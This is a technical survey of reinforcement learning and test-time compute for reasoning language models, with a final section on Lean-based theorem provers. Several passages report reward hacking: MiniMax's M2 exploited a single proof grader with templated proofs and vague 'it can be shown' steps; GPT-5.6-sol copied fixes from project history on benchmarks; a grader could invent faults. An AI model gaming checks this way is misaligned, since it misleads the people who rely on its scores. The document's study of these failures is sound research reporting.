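In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They trained the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

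The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare until about step 4,000 and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a new way of reasoning that emerged in training. However, they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the higher limit may account for some of the change.

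The base model could have picked up such habits from its web training data, which included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, the researchers used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version, so RL can improve reasoning without examples from earlier reasoning models. But in other early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters barely improved and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method needed a base model that could already solve some of the problems.

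R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first trained on thousands of readable examples, which lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. Further RL and other training raised it to 79.8%.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

R1-Zero has no search tree, though Guo and colleagues tried AlphaZero's approach. They had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over those steps with MCTS and a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. They give two reasons for abandoning it.

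One reason is the number of possible continuations. In chess, AlphaZero has at most a few thousand moves to choose from, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, and a single step of reasoning may contain dozens of them. The team capped the number of continuations from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The other reason is that the team could not train a value model accurate enough to judge unfinished reasoning. AlphaZero's training loop depends on the value function improving along with the policy, but the team's value model did not improve in this way.

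They also tried *process reward models*, which score each step of an answer instead of only the result. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a given step is correct. People can't label enough steps, and labels from other models were not good enough. The policy also learns to exploit a trained scorer's mistakes, so the scorer needs retraining. Process reward models helped rank finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

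Lean avoids much of this difficulty because it computes exactly what remains to be proved after every tactic. That may be why tree search worked for Aristotle and AlphaProof. Guo and colleagues give no measurements for DeepSeek's failed attempts, and they caution that the failures don't show the methods can't work. MCTS improved answers when they used it with a value model trained in advance, but they could not make the language model improve repeatedly by learning from its own searches.

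### Backtracking in a chain of thought

A chain of thought can perform some of the functions of a search tree. In one example from the paper, R1-Zero has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. After some more work, it returns to the original equation and starts again. In a search tree, the original equation would be the root and the fourth-degree equation a position on one branch. The model goes down that branch and back to the root within one continuous text.

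Because the failed attempt stays in the text, later steps can use it, which isn't possible when attempts are independent. On 366 competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 of its answers barely improved that figure. R1 also uses more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on easy ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

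But the text does not keep the visit counts and average values that guide a tree search, so nothing ensures that the model returns to the most promising unfinished branch. An early mistake also stays in the text and can influence everything after it. Guo and colleagues found that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. On AIME 2024, it solved 79.8% of the problems in a single attempt but 90.0% when given 64 attempts, so starting again found solutions that backtracking within one attempt missed.

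### What more RL buys

The standard picture of this kind of training comes from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against the amount of RL, and the other plots it against the computation per answer, both on logarithmic scales without numbers. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the slopes from those charts in *How well does RL scale* (2025). A hundred times as much computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much RL. Later charts for OpenAI's o3 were roughly consistent with this. By these estimates, ten times as much RL has about the same effect as three times as much computation per answer. In Jones's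 experiments with Hex, ten times as much training had about the same effect as fifteen times as much search.

The early increases in RL were cheap because RL started as a tiny part of the cost of training. R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour, and Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of the compute used to train the base model. Once RL costs as much as training the base model, ten times as much RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord believed that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. He argued that most of the benefit came from longer chains of thought, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

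The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that a few points on an unlabelled chart can't support the 10,000-fold figure, and that better training methods have probably made RL more efficient since. It also noted that comparing slopes leaves out the tasks that RL made possible and that no amount of test-time compute could achieve before. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the total cost.

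Khatri and colleagues have much better data, though from smaller models. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes and found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With the invented values R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 0.43 after 5,000 hours, 0.54 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 20,000, but only 0.61 after 100,000.

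A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour RL run closely predicted performance in the second half. Some training choices mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, the score at which it levels off, while others changed the ceiling itself. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and training recipe, and reaching it doesn't mean that RL can't produce further gains with a different model or recipe.

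These predictions concern new problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such predictions depends on the training mixture and the field tested. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of answers to generate per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off.

RL also takes more chip time than its number of calculations suggests, because most of the work is generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in ordinary training. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations takes twice as many GPU-hours in RL. Laboratories have kept paying for it. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months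 to increased RL compute.

### New abilities or better odds

RLVR might teach a model to solve new kinds of problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models solved more with many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the solve rate of a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its trained version. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

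For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were reaching correct answers by lucky guesses. They read the reasoning for 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. In this test, which covered only two problems, the answers were much like those the base model was already likely to write. In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the tests could detect when training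 widened the range of problems a model could solve.

A pass@k comparison can show whether a correct answer is within reach of k attempts, but not that an ability was already present in any stronger sense, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. An untrained AlphaZero network would also play a champion's game by chance if it played for long enough. Yue and colleagues accept this point, but answer that a few hundred attempts is a realistic number. Their result therefore means that these RL runs mostly made it easy to find solutions that could already be found with effort. Losing the rare solutions does matter to anyone who has a good checker and can make many attempts, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues. The paper also shows that a higher single-attempt score can hide such losses, though its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics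 benchmarks.

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on mixed reasoning tasks and reported solutions that the base model could not find. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

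Another reply is that a benchmark average hides which problems a model gains and loses during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable stopped being so. Some of the apparent gain could be luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even without training. The paper also found that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks as a whole, which is harder to attribute to luck.

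Cheng and colleagues compared models' methods as well as their answers. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics benchmarks, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt per problem and worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

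Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. Cheng and colleagues themselves explain their results without any new methods. In their explanation, RL makes some existing methods more likely and others less likely, which widens or narrows the range of solved problems depending on which methods a task needs.

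Two papers from November 2026 examine how RL affects models' internal features. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that the features a model learned before RL stay largely unchanged, which helps it improve on easy problems more than on hard ones. Learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the model then forgets some easy ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers models gave without changing how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This result covers only one narrow internal signal, and a model could still learn to combine old features in new ways.

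The evidence suggests that the RL runs researchers have studied mainly made models more likely to produce correct answers they could already reach, with some real gains in ability on problems the base model rarely solves. This evidence is a weaker guide to the leading models, because the academic runs lasted from a few hundred to a few thousand steps on models of modest size, and the leading companies don't publish comparable tests of their base models.

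### When random rewards work

Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

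This is surprising because random advantages should cancel out. The review sets out three competing explanations:

- Clipping may favour habits the model already has. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.05 gets no further push above 0.06, but a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which may help it on these problems.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
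- Strong models may benefit from random updates for other reasons. Some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible overlap between the training data and MATH. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that the prompt affects the outcome of training with random rewards. In its experiments, training OLMo-2 this way on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The same was true of Qwen and Llama models. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

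A Qwen2.5-Math model's gain on an old mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new reward taught it anything. This concern applies to one of Zuo and colleagues' main results on majority-vote training, which used the same model and benchmark. It also makes the pass@k dispute harder to settle, because a base model that has memorised some solutions will look stronger when it gets hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues partly guard against this by including a Llama model and recent programming problems. A convincing study of a new reward would include a run with random rewards, a model from another family and a benchmark newer than the models it tests.

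## Sampling, voting and checking at answer time

A language model can use more computation on each question after training, without changing its weights. *Sequential* and *parallel* methods both do this without needing a search tree. Sequential methods extend or revise a single answer, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Parallel methods produce separate answers and then choose among them.

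| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | A question and a larger budget for reasoning | One answer | Extra steps change nothing, or replace a right answer with a wrong one |
| Independent attempts | The same question, k times | k answers | Each newly solved problem takes far more attempts than the last |
| Majority vote | k answers that a program can compare | The most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |
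| Best-of-N | N answers and a score for each | The answer with the highest score | Some wrong answers score highly |
| Revision | An answer and a critique of it | A new answer | Revision spoils as many right answers as it repairs |

Two papers from 2024 raised hopes for these methods. Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model could match a much larger one on problems it already solved some of the time, if it used the extra computation well, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The other paper, *Large Language Monkeys*, found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. Majority voting and selection by a reward model levelled off much sooner, often failing to pick a right answer the model had produced. *Towards Better Exploration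 in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computation.

### Thinking for longer

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, the simplest way to control the length of a chain of thought. A program cuts the reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, or prolongs it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait".

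Many commercial models now have an effort setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, raising this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increases the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens.

The highest effort setting is not always worth its price. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort and 73 at "xhigh", gaining five and losing eight. Each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would, so this isn't good evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. The evidence on cost is stronger. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average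 cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. The largest cost increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold.

Some of the apparent gain from higher effort on those software tasks came from reading the correct fix in the project history. GPT-5.6-sol did this in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

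One recommended strategy is to start at the lowest effort setting and move up only after an answer fails a check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting, which is unsurprising because it allows several attempts, up to the top setting. More usefully, it cost less for most of the proprietary models, but it needs a reliable check.

More reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models about an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with a larger reasoning budget. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. But its accuracy stayed flat when the researchers asked for longer reasoning,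 so the longer responses may have been a result of confusion rather than its cause. The researchers designed these tasks to cause errors, and accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning.

OpenAI's o3 similarly declined on a benchmark about what people believe others believe, from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest, according to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) made six open models answer at different points in their reasoning. Their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak, although choosing the peak after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the loss. Most of the later steps made no difference to accuracy.

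### What a vote can find

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, works for answers such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't choose among essays, because no two would match.

As in majority-vote training, the result depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the most common answer is wrong, a large vote almost always picks it, whereas a single attempt is sometimes right. With many attempts, the benchmark score therefore approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. Before that point, the score can rise steadily. On *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, every doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by about the same amount, up to the 16 attempts tested.

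### How the checker sets the ceiling

A checker can pick out a right answer that a vote would discard because it is rare. Suppose that 1% of attempts are right, and that a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in three is right. Drawing more attempts only makes it more likely that the checker accepts something. With 100 attempts, it has a 95% chance of accepting at least one, but an accepted answer still has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

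More generally, if a share p of attempts is right, and the checker accepts a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In the example, reducing f from 2% to 0.1% would raise this share to 91%. Using the original checker with a model that is right 10% of the time would raise it to 85%. With Lean, f is close to zero for a correctly stated theorem, so more attempts can keep helping.

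Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming. They used the original tests of two benchmarks as the checker, and larger sets of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs worked. Weaker models solved fewer tasks, and those of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

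Extra attempts can make the accepted answers worse. Easy tasks pass early, so the later attempts go to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted. If the penalty is four times the benefit of a right program, accepting a program that is right with probability q is worth q − 4(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 80%. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test, even with free computation.

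Picking the answer with the highest score has a similar weakness, because it favours answers that the scorer overrates, and a larger pool contains more of them (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*). *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that search guided by a trained verifier did better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but worse with many. Those tests used old models with 7 billion parameters. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found sustained gains when a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked its own random samples. The point at which more samples stop helping evidently depends on the quality of the checker.

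### A comparison on recent models

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on five inexpensive reasoning models in October 2026, counting the cost of selection as well as generation. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, and at least one of the three was right in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most of the task's public examples gave a right answer in 453 cases, compared with 376 when the model judged its own programs. In many of the cases where the model failed to pick an available right program, it returned no usable choice. Keeping the first program whenever that happened would have raised the total to 437.

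Imperfect tests did little harm here, which fits the formula. These models solved 84% of the tasks with a single attempt, so most programs that passed were right. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the judge (again with a fallback) picked a right answer in 186 of 292 cases, and a three-way vote did so in 182. The difference could be due to chance, and the vote cost 12–21% less.

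Revision was less useful. If a share p of first answers is right, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a model that starts at 50% gains 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 80% loses 4. On 60 mathematics problems, one round of self-criticism raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 48 and lowered Qwen3-Next's from 31 to 30. On tasks in simulated apps, where actions can't be undone, stopping to review progress every two steps lowered Flash's total from 78 to 55 out of 160.

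Giving the cheaper model extra computation did not always make it the better buy. With three attempts and a judge, Flash solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt at $0.103 each. Flash would cost roughly half as much at its off-peak price, but it would still solve fewer problems.

### Graders for proofs in ordinary language

A proof written in ordinary language has no short final answer to compare, and no program can check it exactly. Developers therefore train language models to grade such proofs.

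Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. A grader model then learned by RL to list a proof's faults and score it, with a higher reward the closer its score was to the human one. The grader could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but listing faults that don't exist, so a second model, also trained on expert marks, judges whether the faults are real, and its assessment scales the grader's reward.

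The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Its reward is based 76% on the grader's score for the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A worthless proof with an accurate list of its faults earns 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect earns nothing. As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader needs new examples. To label them, the system grades each new proof many times and keeps the lowest score supported by enough confirmed criticisms. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

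For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It takes the 64 best, pairs each with eight of its critiques, and writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians gave it full marks on five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, for 35 points out of 42. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini Deep Think also scored 35 at the 2025 IMO, with official marking by the contest's coordinators.

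Repeated grading lowers f only if the grader doesn't make the same mistake every time. The Chinese company MiniMax ran into this problem when it trained an earlier model, M2, against a single grader. According to the company's own account, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the share of proofs that this grader scored highly and an independent one scored poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs became three times as long, followed a fixed template, and used phrases such as "it can be shown" at the difficult steps. *MaxProof* also reports that when an independent judge re-marked 30 proofs with perfect scores, it considered only 17% correct.

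That judge makes mistakes too. In one published case, M2 correctly answered yes to a 2010 IMO problem about moving coins between six boxes, but the judge's output gave the answer as no. The judge's argument relies on a weighted total never changing modulo 2011, but a single legal move takes it from 63 to 66. M2's proof still deserved a low mark because it left its main claims unproved.

For the next model, M3, MiniMax had three judges score each proof and used the lowest score. If each judge accepted 10% of wrong proofs and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.1%. Judges often miss the same errors, so the real figure is probably higher. The rule also rejects more correct proofs, but Chen and colleagues accept that loss because training reinforces any wrong proof that scores well. M3 then learned from these judgements to grade and repair proofs.

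MaxProof, the search that M3 uses on contest problems, starts with 32 proofs and takes the lowest of four grades for each. In each of up to 10 rounds, it selects four promising proofs and produces two new versions of each, one that repairs the listed faults and one that tries a different route. It stops early if two proofs get full marks, because a single perfect score could be a grading error. The top four proofs then compete in pairs. MaxProof raised M3's score from 27 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USAMO, the American olympiad. The published grading prompt has a slot for a reference solution, although in the paper's description of the algorithm, the grader receives only the problem and the proof. If the contest runs used a reference solution, the search had help that wouldn't exist for an open problem.

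The paper's round-by-round scores suggest that the two gains came from different sources. For the IMO, the best of the first 32 proofs for each problem total 24 points, and revision raised that to 35. For the USAMO, the best initial proofs already total 36, so perfect selection without revision would have matched the final score. These totals are rough, since 24 is less than the 27 points reported for a single attempt, and the notes on one USAMO problem place its first perfect proof four rounds later than the table does. Revision raised the USAMO total to 40, but the system scored only 36 because the final comparison on one problem chose a proof worth 2 points over one worth 6. On the last IMO problem, no proof scored a point in any round, so better selection could not have helped.

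## Purpose-built search against a simple loop in mathematics

AlphaProof, Aristotle and MaxProof each surround a language model with a hand-designed search procedure that selects which unfinished proof to extend and how to divide the work. Lean also allows a simpler loop, in which a general language model writes a proof, reads the errors Lean reports, edits the proof, and repeats until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out. Several teams compared the two approaches during 2026, and in most of the comparisons the simple loop did as well or better.

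### One hundred solved problems

*Formal Conjectures* gives scores for several systems on the 100 statements from its AlphaProof test, none of which is an open problem.

| System | How it worked | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One answer, no tools | 22.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | One answer, no tools | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | One answer, no tools | 38.6% |
| AlphaProof | Tree search, 1,000 simulations | 43.1% |
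| AlphaProof | Tree search, 16,000 simulations | 48.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | Repeated use of Lean | 62% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, AlphaProof and a search over partial proofs | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repeated use of Lean | 68% |

Access to Lean raised Luna's score by 35 points, while sixteen times as much tree search raised AlphaProof's by less than 6. But AlphaProof, with only 3 billion parameters and no test-time RL, still beat every general model that had to answer in one try. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that tree search is a poor method for a model of that size.

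The top two scores are also hard to compare because they differ by two problems, each comes from a single run, and the underlying models are different. Claude Opus 5 was already well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, so the search in AlphaProof Nexus may have made up for a weaker model. The most useful comparison would be Gemini 3.1 Pro with only Lean, which the table doesn't include.

The test is also easier than its source suggests. Only 50 of the 100 statements are research results. Of the rest, 34 are checks that a definition behaves as intended, nine are basic facts about new definitions, and seven come from textbooks.

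### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They built four versions of it, so readers can see what each part contributes.

The basic agent gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model edits the file, and Lean compiles it after each change and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model records its findings in a comment in the file, and a new session starts from that file. Several copies of the agent can work on the same problem without sharing information.

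The other three agents add to this loop:

| Agent | Addition |
|---|---|
| Basic with AlphaProof | The model can send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message |
| Basic with evolution | Ten copies share a collection of partial proofs and build on one another's work |
| Full | Both |

Lean gives no partial credit for an unfinished proof, so the shared collection needs some other measure of promise. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven partial proofs at a time by their plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings and chooses the next partial proof to extend by the score

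q + c · √N / (1 + n)

Here q is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, n is how often the system has already chosen this partial proof, N is the total number of choices, and c is 0.2. This is AlphaZero's selection rule without the policy's probability, applied to partial proofs instead of moves. After 16 choices, a partial proof with a rating of 0.9 that the system has chosen ten times scores 0.97. An untried one with a rating of 0.6 scores 1.4, so the system chooses it next.

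Erdős problem 125 is an example of how the full agent uses these parts. It is one of more than 1,200 problems by Paul Erdős and his collaborators catalogued on a website. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is to determine whether, however high one counts, the sums of a number from A and a number from B still make up at least some fixed, positive share of the whole numbers up to that point.

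They don't, because powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The proof repeatedly uses closer coincidences between larger powers to thin out the sums. In the example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three bounds but failed to prove the main claim. Gemini then split that claim into smaller lemmas, including one about nearly equal powers and one about the resulting gaps, and AlphaProof proved them all.

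The researchers ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had a Lean statement. It solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

They then tried the other agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent solved all nine. Their main cost comparison covers six of these. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agents on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other four. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop clearly helped on two of the six.

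This comparison favours the full agent, which makes the basic agent's tie more impressive. The nine problems are the ones the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent could do no better than tie, and nobody knows which of the other 344 it would have solved.

Changing the model mattered more than changing the search. The basic loop solved none of the nine problems when Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and giving the Flash version access to AlphaProof did not help. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 hours of TPU time per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they chose the full agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the work, and that language models have improved a great deal since then.

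### How h1 works

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simple loop could match specialised provers if it had good tools and enough money. Their system, mainly from Meta, is a *harness*, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop around a language model. It has no search tree and no rule for splitting a theorem into lemmas.

The model works on one Lean file. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, a second call to a language model summarizes the session's verified progress and failed ideas. The model then continues from the same file with that summary. The run ends only when a proof is accepted or the budget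 runs out. One successful attempt produced 1,123 of these summaries.

With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems now in PutnamBench in one run each, at an average cost of $9.17. It solved the other two in further attempts, one of them after its statement had been corrected. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO and settled eight of 236 research statements that *Formal Conjectures* listed as open.

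Scores like these depend heavily on the model, so comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. Running h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 100 solved problems from *Formal Conjectures* allows such a comparison with DeepMind's agent. With a limit of $25 per problem, h1 matched the 66% that DeepMind's agent scored with a limit of $100. With a limit of $150, h1 scored 73%.

Goedel-Architect is a prover that plans a set of lemmas and assigns a separate agent to each. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Goedel-Architect and h1 both solved 75.6% of PutnamBench in one attempt, at $0.44 and $0.46 per problem respectively. With a larger budget, h1 solved 598 problems in one attempt, for about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each, but it needed four attempts and started from proofs in ordinary language.

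Goedel-Architect's developers had also tested a simple loop with the same model, and it solved only 54.5% of a 200-problem sample even with 32 attempts. Their planning method looked essential compared with that loop but added very little compared with h1, so the apparent value of a search method depends on how well its designers built the simple alternative.

### Erdős problems at matched models

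Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the six Erdős problems in the main comparison of the Nexus agents. On the five that all three systems solved at least once, the results were:

| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Nexus basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus full agent, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

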